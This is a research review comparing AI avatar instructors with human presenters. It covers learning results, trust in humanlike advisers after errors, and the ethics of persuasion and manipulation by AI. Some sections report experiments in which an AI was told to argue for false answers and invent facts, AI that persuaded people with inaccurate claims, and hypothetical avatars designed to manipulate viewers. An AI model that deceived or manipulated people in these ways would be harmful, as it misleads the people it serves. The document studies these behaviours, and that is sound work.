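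Most experiments on whether humanlike presenters improve learning and retention keep the content the same and change the presenter. For *Generative AI for learning*, Leiker, Gyllen and colleagues (2023) took a filmed lesson on energy sources and made a second version with a Synthesia avatar that matched the instructor in age, gender and race. Adults from a professional learning network watched one version or the other. At least one person who watched the avatar seemed not to notice that it was AI-generated, and asked where the AI-generated content came in.

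Li, Barry and Cukurova also made an AI version of their food hygiene video, with help from Synthesia's engineers. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan showed Turkish undergraduates two ten-minute lessons on using game elements in teaching. *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* (2026) reports a German trial in which engineering students learned about fuel cells. Kašiković and colleagues taught Serbian students basic spreadsheet functions, but their trial compared a talking avatar with an unseen human instructor who spoke over a screen recording.

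In two other experiments, AI wrote the script as well. Netland and colleagues had ChatGPT write lectures on four topics and made AI copies of the four teachers who had taught those topics on film. Each participant saw two human-made and two AI-generated videos on different topics. In *From recorded to AI-generated instructional videos*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught Chinese university students eight rare English words, using a language model to write the lecture and software to copy the teacher's face. Any difference in learning in these two experiments could come from the script rather than the presenter.

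The last column of the table below gives a rough 95% range for the AI instructor's advantage in standard deviations, based on the published results. A negative number means the human instructor did better.

| Experiment | People (AI / human) | Measure | AI | Human | Likely range of AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiker and colleagues | 52 / 31 | Points gained between tests before and after | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.4 to +0.5 |
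| Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan | 48 / 52 | Test score out of 10 | 7.29 | 7.35 | −0.4 to +0.4 |
| Netland and colleagues | 447, who all saw both | Exam score per topic, out of 3 | 1.23 | 1.24 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | About 95 / 95 | Recognition out of 100, after 30 minutes | 63.1 | 60.1 | −0.1 to +0.5 |
| | | Recall out of 100, after 30 minutes | 52.3 | 56.5 | −0.5 to +0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 38 / 38 | Words remembered out of 8 | 7.50 | 6.53 | +0.2 to +1.1 |
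| | | Transfer score out of 24 | 18.11 | 16.87 | −0.1 to +0.8 |
| *Learning Gain and User Experience* | 7 / 6 | Median number of newly correct answers, out of 7 | 5 | 4.5 | Too few people for a useful range |
| Kašiković and colleagues | 19 / 21 | Knowledge test, practical task, and repeat task after seven days | No significant difference | No significant difference | About 0.6 either side of the observed difference |

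Only the vocabulary experiment found a significant difference in learning, in favour of the AI instructor. But a difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two instructors teach equally well. To show that, researchers have to choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. A reasonable limit here is 0.2 standard deviations, the average benefit of having a character at all. If the two instructors really are equal, an experiment with separate groups needs about 430 people in each for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than this limit.

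Only the experiment by Netland and colleagues is large enough to meet this standard. The experiments by Leiker and colleagues and by Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan cannot rule out a disadvantage for the AI instructor twice as large as the benefit of having a character. The Synthesia study is larger, but its recall result does not rule out a sizeable disadvantage either. The two 2026 trials are much too small, and the German researchers warn against taking their result as proof of equivalence. Xu and colleagues planned their sample to detect only a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), so their finding of no significant difference in transfer is also weak evidence.

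Still, some results favor AI instructors and others go against them, and the studies cover several countries, subjects and avatar programs. If AI instructors had a large disadvantage, at least one study would probably have found it.

### How far to trust these comparisons

A test that barely measures learning can hide differences between instructors. Li and colleagues tested recognition with yes–no questions, on which guessing would yield an average of 50 out of 100. Scores were only 60 to 63, which left little room for one instructor to show an advantage. In the German trial, some scores were instead close to the maximum. After one video, students in the human-presenter group had a median score of 6 out of 7, and one student had answered everything correctly before watching.

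The largest experiment also has signs of noisy data. Netland and colleagues recruited 955 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and excluded more than half of them for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. The remaining participants got only about 41% of the exam questions right. Those who said they knew the topics did slightly worse than those who didn't, with a correlation of −0.18, and more educated participants also did slightly worse. Real knowledge should have helped, so some participants may have exaggerated what they knew or answered carelessly. Careless answers would have hidden part of any true difference between the instructors.

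The study also recruited its two groups, which saw the videos in different orders, two weeks apart. Since everyone saw both kinds of instructor, a difference between the groups shouldn't favour either kind overall. The result is therefore still the best evidence that the two kinds are roughly equal, at least for short lectures and multiple-choice questions.

In the Serbian trial, the analysis included only 19 of the 32 people who began in the avatar group, compared with 25 of 27 in a group that read text and looked at screenshots. Kašiković and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to missed sessions. If weaker students were more likely to miss sessions, the avatar group's results look better than they should. Even so, that group had the lowest average on the knowledge test and on the task a week later, though chance could easily explain the differences.

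The better retention in the vocabulary experiment may not extend to other subjects. Students who watched the AI instructor remembered about one more word out of eight. Xu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic voice pronounced the words more clearly and consistently, and that the AI-written script flowed better. Either would help with vocabulary but might do little for a lesson on machinery. The two groups' combined retention and transfer scores did not differ significantly.

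These experiments also provide little evidence about long-term memory. Most of them tested people on the day of the lesson, and only the Serbian trial tested them again after a week. The safety manager needs workers to remember the isolator switch when the belt jams, which could be months later. In *Do AI avatars teach as well as humans?* (2025), Cukurova and Li, two of the three researchers behind the food hygiene experiment, limit their claim to lecture-style videos of about seven minutes. They also suggest that a video's visual design matters more for memory than who presents it, because people remembered some items better depending on what was on the screen at the time.

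### Learners prefer people

Although learners do about equally well with both kinds of instructor, they often prefer the human. In Netland and colleagues' study, participants rated their experience 4.17 out of 5 for the human-made videos and 4.03 for the AI-generated ones. The difference was much larger in the Turkish study, where students gave the human instructor's lessons 59.5 and the AI instructor's 46.8 on an engagement scale from 15 to 105. The AI instructor scored particularly low for empathy. One student compared its voice to the woman in a navigation system, and another said the voice would have been fine without the unnatural gestures.

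The preference didn't appear in every study. Leiker and colleagues found no significant difference in how people rated the lessons, and Li and colleagues found none in how people described the instructors. They hadn't told participants that the instructor was artificial, though Cukurova and Li report that a few noticed something slightly off.

The preference may matter more outside an experiment. Li and colleagues made participants watch the whole video before they could continue, and the Turkish students watched in a computer laboratory with headphones on. A worker at home can mute the conveyor lesson or leave it running in another window. If an unengaging avatar makes more people do that, it will teach less in practice than a filmed trainer, even if people who pay attention learn the same amount from both. A company could test this by randomly assigning its trainees to one version or the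 other and recording who finishes and how they score.

Students in the Turkish focus group said they could ignore the instructor's oddities if the subject interested them or if they meant to learn from the video. This is only somewhat reassuring for mandatory safety training, where viewers may not be interested in the subject or intend to learn.

### Whether trust helps people learn

A designer might make an avatar more trustworthy in the hope that people will learn more from it. Schroeder and colleagues reason that learners who don't find a virtual human trustworthy and credible may ignore what it teaches.

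The evidence that trusting a virtual human helps people learn from it is weak. In 2021, Schroeder, Chiou and Craig found that trust affected how people perceived a virtual human but not necessarily how much they learned from it. The study left open whether the trust measure explained this result. A general trust rating doesn't distinguish trust in the speaker from trust in the message, and a person can have either without the other.

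In a 2023 experiment, Schroeder and colleagues showed 92 American undergraduates a five-minute video in which a virtual woman with a recorded human voice corrected four misconceptions about genetically modified food. The students then filled in the standard 12-item trust questionnaire twice, once about "the information" and once about "the instructor". They also rated the credibility of each and retook the knowledge test they had taken before the video.

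The students trusted the message (about 5.3 out of 7) more than the speaker (about 4.7). Only trust in the message was significantly related to their final test scores.

| Rating | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|
| Trust in the message | 0.23 |
| Credibility of the message | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Trust in the speaker | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Credibility of the speaker | −0.05 (not significant) |

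In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, trust in the message accounted for about 5% of the variation in students' final scores, while an earlier test of their knowledge accounted for about 30%. Schroeder and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that trust predicted learning nearly as well as prior knowledge did. They compare two slopes, 0.61 extra test points for each point on the trust scale and 0.64 for each question a student had answered correctly on the earlier test. The scales have different units, so similar slopes don't mean similar predictive power.

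Even the 5% may largely reflect prior knowledge, because students who knew more before the video also tended to trust the message more. When we hold the earlier test score constant, the correlation between trust in the message and the final score falls from 0.23 to about 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 92 students. The experiment also couldn't show whether raising trust improves learning, because Schroeder and colleagues varied only the wording of the lesson, which had no effect on either kind of trust.

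The other experiments also found that better impressions didn't mean better results. The Chinese students trusted the AI instructor slightly less than the filmed one (4.16 versus 4.76 out of 7, a difference that just missed statistical significance), but remembered more of its words. Netland and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between how much people enjoyed the videos and their exam scores. In the Serbian trial, ratings of clarity and engagement were also almost unrelated to performance.

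One likely reason is that people can remember a statement without believing it. When tested on which switch the instructor told workers to use, a sceptic who listened closely can answer as well as someone who trusts every word. Trust should matter more when workers have to decide whether to follow the instruction, but none of these tests required that decision. Trust may also affect whether people choose to keep watching, which most of the experiments left out.

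A more realistic face is a poor way to improve learning through trust, because it is most likely to raise trust in the speaker, which was unrelated to test scores in the 2023 experiment.

### Why accurate lessons cannot show calibration

Nearly all the lessons in these experiments were accurate. Netland and colleagues checked ChatGPT's scripts for invented facts, and two experts checked the script that Xu and colleagues used. The virtual woman in the 2023 experiment was correcting errors.

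When a lesson is accurate, a learner who accepts every claim without thinking can score as well as one who checks each claim against other knowledge. An instructor who makes learners less critical could even raise the average score. Equal scores for AI and filmed instructors therefore don't show that viewers are equally alert to mistakes by each.

The difference between the two learners would show only if the lesson contained an error and the test used the correct answer.

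## Whether viewers accept a humanlike presenter's errors

Researchers have tested reactions to deliberate errors more often with advisers than with lecturers. In most of these experiments, people answer a question before and after an on-screen character or robot recommends an answer. Experimenters control how often the recommendation is wrong to see whether a human face or body makes people slower to lose trust or more willing to give up a correct answer.

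### Trust that survives errors

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known evidence that people make allowances for humanlike advisers. In its three experiments, people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust in the more humanlike advisers was harder to break down, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The difference between advisers grew when people were more uncertain, and largely disappeared when the advisers tried to win back trust as a person would, for example by apologising.

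De Visser and colleagues concluded that two competing views of how people respond to machines can both be right, depending on how humanlike the machine is. One view is that people apply the same social norms to machines as to each other, so they should forgive a machine much as they would a colleague. The other, from theories of automation, is that people respond to machines differently than they do to people.

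Resilience can make trust calibration better or worse. Suppose viewers accept 90% of what two synthetic warehouse instructors tell them, then catch both in a mistake. Acceptance falls to 60% for the plain instructor and 75% for the humanlike one. If both instructors are still right 95% of the time, viewers now undertrust the humanlike one by 20 points and the plain one by 35. But if the warehouse has replaced its conveyors and only half of the instructions still apply, viewers overtrust the humanlike instructor by 25 points and the plain one by 10. Resilience worsens calibration when errors signal that the source has become unreliable, as they did in these experiments.

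A later experiment, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024), tried to reproduce the effect in a learning task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they made a guess alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. Each participant worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations were all correct at first, then 67.5% correct, then 50%, and finally always wrong. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

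The design may explain part of the disagreement. If the experimenters divided the words evenly, each agent gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability, so an agent that was right two thirds of the time made only about two more mistakes than a perfect one. Each participant also watched four agents get worse together, so doubts about one could have spread to the others. Uncertainty is a less likely explanation, because De Visser and colleagues found more resilience when people were uncertain, and people guessing at words in a language they don't know are probably very uncertain.

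Sixty people is a small sample, but each person judged every agent, which makes comparisons more precise. A simple comparison of two agents would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large resilience effect in this kind of learning, but it could have missed a small one. As evidence about teaching videos, it deserves at least as much weight as the original study.

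### When a mistake feels like a personal breach

An expressive presenter might instead lose more trust than a plain one after the same mistake. People expect more of someone who nods, makes eye contact and seems to listen, so they may take the mistake as bad manners rather than the technical fault they would see in a plain machine.

De Visser later helped to test this idea with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 men talk and make joint decisions with the robot in sessions of about two and a half hours. Pepper gestured, nodded, made eye contact and murmured "uh-huh" with half of the men, and gave the others comparable answers without moving. Sometimes it behaved properly, and sometimes it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks or gave badly reasoned suggestions.

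The men became less willing to accept Pepper's recommendations after it made errors, whichever version they had. But the researchers' account, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors made people more suspicious of the expressive robot in particular. In IMPO's reprint of that account, *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers explain that an animated robot's error engages the mental processes people use to judge each other, while a motionless robot's error looks mechanical. Exploratory brain measurements were consistent with this. Hormone levels were harder to interpret. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that oxytocin, which people often associate with bonding, rose after errors by both versions even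 as trust fell.

Many of Pepper's errors, such as interrupting, were rude as well as wrong, so the experiment can't show that a polite factual error would also feel like a breach. The synthetic instructor in the conveyor lesson gives its wrong instruction pleasantly and never interrupts. The men also had a fair chance of noticing that Pepper was behaving badly, while a new worker has no reason to notice the instructor's error. Even if expressive presenters do lose more trust when viewers catch their errors, that doesn't protect viewers from the errors they miss.

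An agent that notices its own mistake may lose less trust, though the evidence is mixed. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a robot that showed humanlike emotion in its face and voice after an obvious error. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error, perhaps because the reaction suggested that it understood the situation. *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents corrected their own mistakes during a shared task but did not fully regain people's trust.

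An avatar company can add an apologetic expression at almost no cost. This would help viewers calibrate their trust if the avatar also corrected the error, but would harm calibration if the avatar only looked sorry and kept making mistakes at the same rate.

### Unreliable advice with and without a human form

Holbrook and colleagues' experiments tested how often people defer to an adviser whose opinions are worthless. Participants played a simulated drone operator. They saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two thirds of a second. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the 12 rounds. Participants did not learn during the task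 whether they or the robot had been right.

In the second experiment, 423 people each worked online with one of three virtual robots.

| Robot | Share of answers people reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid with a face, gestures and spoken replies | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera and the same spoken replies | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its opinions in a text box | 65.1% |

People were right 65% of the time before hearing the robot, so a robot that disagreed at random was right in only about 35% of the disagreements. Although the robots had introduced themselves as fallible, people switched to the robot's answer in two thirds of the disagreements, and their accuracy across all the disagreements fell to 41%.

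The human form seems to have added very little. Holbrook and colleagues report modestly more trust in the humanoid than in the text-box machine, but their statistical model also included the rounds in which the robot agreed. In the disagreements alone, the gap is 2.8 percentage points over roughly 850 decisions per robot, which could easily be due to chance. The talking machine, which had no face, did slightly better than the humanoid. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room was no more influential than a projection of it.

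Uncertainty and perceived competence mattered more. People who changed an answer had been about 50% confident in it, compared with 67% for those who kept theirs. People who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often. A humanlike face might therefore have more effect where it makes an adviser seem competent, but here people rated the humanoid about as intelligent as the other two.

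Feedback could change this, because people who discover an adviser's mistakes can learn when to ignore it. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), students identified 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope with help from a program called SAM, and received feedback after every decision. SAM was right half the time overall: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. It appeared on the screen as either a humanoid robot's face or a camera lens.

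They also varied SAM's voice. SAM spoke in a monotone, with pitch that rose and fell at random, or with pitch that fell when its information was right and rose, as if in a question, on the part that was wrong. The analysis covered 93 students and used d′, the measure of how well people separate good advice from bad.

| Version of SAM | Discrimination (d′) | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 |
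| Humanoid face | 3.06 | 4.93 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 4.55 |
| Random rises and falls | 2.16 | 4.90 |
| Rises that marked errors | 4.54 | 5.39 |

The face made no clear difference to how much students trusted SAM or how well they told its correct advice from its errors. Random tones made SAM sound more human than a monotone did, but they didn't help students judge its advice. Tones that marked errors helped a great deal, so a synthetic voice can convey doubt in a way that listeners use.

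The experiment barely tested a humanlike presenter, because the face was a still picture and students who saw it rated SAM no more humanlike than those who saw the lens. The result for the meaningful tones is also limited, because the students had practised telling them apart and the tones matched SAM's accuracy perfectly. A safety manager who knew which line of the conveyor script to mark as doubtful would do better to correct the line than to mark it.

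Other research also suggests that a human appearance changes what people say about an adviser more than what they do with its advice. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies of interfaces with humanlike faces. Adding a face explained about 2% of the variation in ratings and in behaviour. Making the face more realistic explained about 1% of the variation in ratings and made no difference to behaviour.

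*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which Lee and Nass showed students the opinions of other participants, who were actually fictional, as a text box, a stick figure or a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the text box. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, also found mixed results in experiments on humanlike design, several of which showed no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions.

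### Skill at one task taken as knowledge of another

Viewers can also misplace their trust by carrying it from one subject to another. Yang and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where 24 students solved jigsaw puzzles with a virtual partner while discussing the artwork in the puzzle with it. The experimenters varied the partner's puzzle skill and art knowledge independently, setting each to high or low, and every student worked with all four combinations.

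Students trusted a partner more, and judged it to know more about art, when it was good at the puzzle, although puzzle skill revealed nothing about its knowledge of art. The partner's actual knowledge of art also affected both ratings, so students had some basis for judging it and still let an irrelevant skill influence them. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity.

With people, this inference is often reasonable, because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. It is much less safe with software, because designers can give a clumsy character expert knowledge or a skillful one very little. Viewers who see an instructor neatly demonstrate how to free a stuck box might assume it also understands electrical isolation, even if a different program wrote its lines on that subject. Yang and colleagues measured impressions, though, and did not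 test whether students would believe false statements about art.

### What feedback changes

The most thorough test of whether people learn to distrust an inaccurate AI system used text chat, with no face or voice. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues asked people to answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rate their confidence in each answer. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The experimenters told the AI to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to invent facts.

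The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested how much people relied on the adviser. In the third experiment, about half of the 420 students had conversations, and the rest got only a one-line hint. For the fifth question, the experimenters picked the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had seen the correct answer after every earlier conversation, and others had received no feedback.

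| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Gave up the correct answer, with feedback | Gave up the correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

When students received feedback, they relied on the accurate adviser far more than on the inaccurate one, but otherwise they did not distinguish between the two. The inaccurate adviser's ten-point lead without feedback is well within chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advice. Still, when an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row recommended a different answer, nearly half of the students dropped a correct answer they had felt almost sure of.

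Feedback also made students more likely to follow the accurate adviser into its first mistake: 67% did so, compared with 38% without feedback. These students may have reasoned well. They had just seen the adviser get four answers out of four right, while their own confident answers had been right only twice, because the experimenters chose the questions that way. A common rule for judging short records adds one success and one failure to the count. By that rule, the adviser had a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time and the student had an even chance, so switching was sensible even though the adviser turned out to be wrong. Similarly, a worker who checks the first eleven instructions in the conveyor lesson and finds them correct has good reason to believe the twelfth.

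When people were unsure of their answers, the adviser had even more influence. The first two experiments ended with a question on which each student had little confidence, and the AI argued against the student's answer whether it was right or wrong. With feedback, the AI persuaded 95% of students after a perfect record and 61% after four errors. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. On a two-choice question, the best response to someone who is always wrong is to pick the answer they didn't give, so even the students who received feedback discounted the bad adviser too little.

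A bare hint, which stated an answer without giving reasons, was much less influential. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the shares were 19% and 16%. Feedback seems to matter for any source, while argument adds further influence. A scripted lesson falls somewhere between a bare hint and an argument, since it can explain its claims but can't respond to a viewer's objections.

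In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either a newer AI model or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five questions, including those on which the two already agreed, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, the AI succeeded 90% of the time after four correct answers and 55% after two, while human advisers succeeded 51% and 45% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, and so got less credit for them.

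The AI's advantage did not come from seeming human, since 94% of the people who talked to it correctly identified it as AI. Those who talked to a person were about evenly split on whether it was a person or a machine, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they had agreed. At least in text, people readily accept errors from an adviser they recognise as artificial. This counts against the sceptics' view that knowing a presenter is artificial is enough to put people on their guard.

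Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see errors. Consistent with this, the AI was about as persuasive with no confirmed record in the second experiment as it was with a good one in the first. Trust can still grow somewhat. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 74% of people in a first conversation when its answers were as likely to be false as true, and 90% after four confirmed successes, though Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

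### Why noticing false claims did not become distrust

Students without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, they were as easy to persuade as students whose adviser had been right all along.

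Jones and colleagues suggest that rejecting a claim takes less confidence than condemning the person who made it. A student may feel sure enough to keep an answer but still think the adviser could be right, and without feedback the student can't find out who is. Caution was reasonable with these questions, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who are wrong that often when they feel nearly certain can't infer much about an adviser from a disagreement.

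The design also removed a clue that people normally have, which is how often an adviser contradicts them. Every adviser agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, whatever its accuracy. Outside the laboratory, a bad adviser contradicts a knowledgeable person more often than a good one does. For example, if a mechanic is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a perfect adviser would contradict the mechanic on 10% of them and an adviser that is always wrong would do so on 90%. A beginner who guesses would disagree with either adviser half the time, so only the mechanic could tell the two advisers apart without feedback.

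Students' ratings of the adviser tracked its accuracy somewhat better than their behaviour did, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated how well calibrated their trust was. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, students estimated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong. They gave the accurate adviser 3.0 and the inaccurate one 4.0, but both were equally persuasive on the last question. In the first experiment, students who had seen confirmation of the inaccurate adviser's errors rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its advice.

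Students also struggled to tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought it about as likely that the inaccurate AI had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The reason doesn't affect whether a worker should press the stop button, but it does affect what to do next, because correcting a script fixes an honest error but doesn't help if the presenter's owner wants to mislead people.

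### Who resists false claims

Prior knowledge helped only when people were confident in it. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI's claim was independent of its track record, and found that the AI won more arguments when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (71%). The difference was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to talk out of their answer. When the AI gave only a hint, without an argument, being right gave it no such advantage, so listeners may need to hear an argument for a false claim before they can find the flaw.

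People who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. This fits the possibility, left open by social agency theory, that a presenter who makes viewers think harder could also make them more critical. None of these experiments tested whether a face has that effect.

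A new worker watching the conveyor lesson isn't sure how to isolate the power and can't ask the video questions that might expose a contradiction. An experienced electrician would probably reject the stop-button instruction at once, and might also doubt the rest of the video.

It is uncertain how far the chat results extend to avatars. The questions had surprising answers, and the adviser was trying to persuade participants, whereas most teaching videos with errors are not made to persuade. Jones and colleagues held the conversations in a single session and measured beliefs immediately afterwards. Participants also earned nothing for being right about physics and faced no consequences for being wrong, whereas a person about to put a hand into a machine might check first.

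### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments combined a photorealistic presenter, a lesson containing both true and false claims, and a test of what viewers believed later. The vocabulary experiment comes closest, because it varied both the agent and its accuracy while people were learning. But its agents ranged from a computer to a human and recommended answers one word at a time, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of a realistic synthetic face.

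A direct test would teach viewers about an imaginary machine, so that none of them had prior knowledge of it. Half would see a photorealistic instructor, and half would hear the same voice over plain slides. Each claim would be true in some versions of the lesson and false in others, so that the false claims weren't less plausible than the true ones. Some viewers would get feedback during the lesson, because the chat results suggest that feedback could have a much larger effect than the face. Researchers would also need to choose the difficulty of the claims carefully, because if plain slides already persuaded 89% of viewers, as the chat adviser did in the second experiment, a face could add little.

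In the test, researchers should ask viewers separately what the instructor said, what they think is true and what they would do. They should ask again some weeks later, when viewers may remember the instruction but forget that they doubted it. Studies of teaching agents rarely include such a long delay. Nouwen, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic relationships with Social Pedagogical Agents in education*, reviewed 29 studies of agents with social abilities and found mostly single sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Only one study followed up with learners after two weeks, and it measured their belief in their own abilities.

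An experiment needs many more viewers if the effect is small. If a realistic face raised acceptance of a false claim from 40% to 60%, an experiment with one such claim per viewer would need about 97 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 2.8 points, as between Holbrook and colleagues' humanoid and their text-box machine, it would need about 4,500 per group. Including many false claims in each lesson would reduce these numbers. The delay also raises an ethical problem because participants would go home believing claims the experimenters knew to be false. This is another reason to use an invented machine in the lessons.

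## Persuasion and manipulation by AI avatars

The instructor in the conveyor lesson misleads workers by accident. Other presenters deliver scripts that someone wrote to get a sale, a vote or a medical appointment. Persuasion means trying to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, so it includes good medical advice as well as advertising. Manipulation is influence that wrongs people without forcing them, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. AI avatars make this question more practical, because a company can give its message any face and change the face for each viewer.

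### Three cases and four accounts of manipulation

Consider three invented presenters whose scripts contain nothing false.

- The celebrity. A health service uses an avatar of a famous actor to advise people over 40 to have their blood pressure checked. The avatar explains why, and a caption states that it is AI-generated and that the actor had no part in the advice.
- The teacher's clone. A university teaches statistics with a clone of one of its lecturers. A software company pays the university to insert a line praising the company's program as quick and reliable, which it is. Nobody tells the students or the lecturer about the payment.
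- The lookalike. An insurer's website blends each viewer's profile photograph into the face of its presenter. The resemblance is too slight for viewers to notice.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons. The lookalike fits this description most clearly, because the resemblance affects viewers but is not evidence about the policy. The celebrity partly fits it too, since fame is not evidence about blood pressure. The teacher's clone is harder to classify this way, because a student who thinks "my lecturer knows statistics and likes this program" is reasoning well from a false belief about whose opinion it is.

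Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have argued that manipulation is hidden influence. By this definition, the celebrity case is not manipulation, because the caption explains what viewers are seeing, but the other two cases are. The insurer could avoid manipulating viewers, by the same definition, if it told them that it had made the presenter look like them. Yet some manipulation happens in plain view. A live avatar might start to cry when a customer tries to cancel a subscription. The customer can see what is going on and may still give in to avoid feeling cruel. For this reason, some philosophers treat emotional pressure as a form of manipulation in its own right.

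Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as a kind of trickery also covers the crying avatar. He holds that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. The subscription company knows that nobody is hurt, so it is trying to cause guilt that it considers unwarranted. The university lets students believe that the lecturer is praising the program. The insurer is manipulative if it knows that resemblance is no reason for trust. The health service isn't manipulative if it believes that high blood pressure deserves the attention a famous face attracts.

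Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless: they choose a method because it works and don't care whether it helps people see good reasons. On this view, whether using the celebrity's face is manipulative depends on how the health service chose it. It isn't manipulation if the service wanted people to stop and listen to the explanation, but it may be, even with the caption, if the service tested forty faces and kept the one that produced the most bookings.

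| Account | Celebrity | Teacher's clone | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly manipulative | Unclear | Manipulative |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Trickery | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if the insurer knows resemblance is no reason for trust |
| Carelessness | Depends on why the health service chose the face | Manipulative | Manipulative |

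Klenk's account fits automated advertising best. Software can try thousands of faces and keep whichever sells most, without anyone at the company intending to deceive. But choosing a face to suit the viewer isn't always careless. A skin clinic might match the presenter's skin tone to the viewer's to help the viewer recognise a rash, which looks different on dark and light skin.

Manipulation and overtrust are different faults. The health service's avatar is arguably not manipulative, but the actor's face could make bad advice more convincing too, so viewers' trust may match the accuracy of the advice less closely. The university, by contrast, would still have tried to manipulate students even if they ignored the line about the software. An experiment showing that an avatar is persuasive therefore doesn't show that it is manipulative. To judge that, we need to know what its makers hid and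 why they chose the face.

### How persuasive AI is in text alone

Language models persuade people well without a face or voice. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information about its partner had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information.

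Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. After a typed conversation of about 14 minutes, the AI had moved participants' agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters moved it by 8 points and ordinary people by 5.

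The AI seems to have won through volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims also changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were linked to about as much change as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much the partner actually had.

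A speaking avatar can't easily deliver information at that rate. At 150 words a minute, 294 words take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long before replying. So an avatar may need its face and voice just to make up for the facts it leaves out. But a viewer can't glance back at a spoken claim to check it, the way a reader can.

Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When the researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

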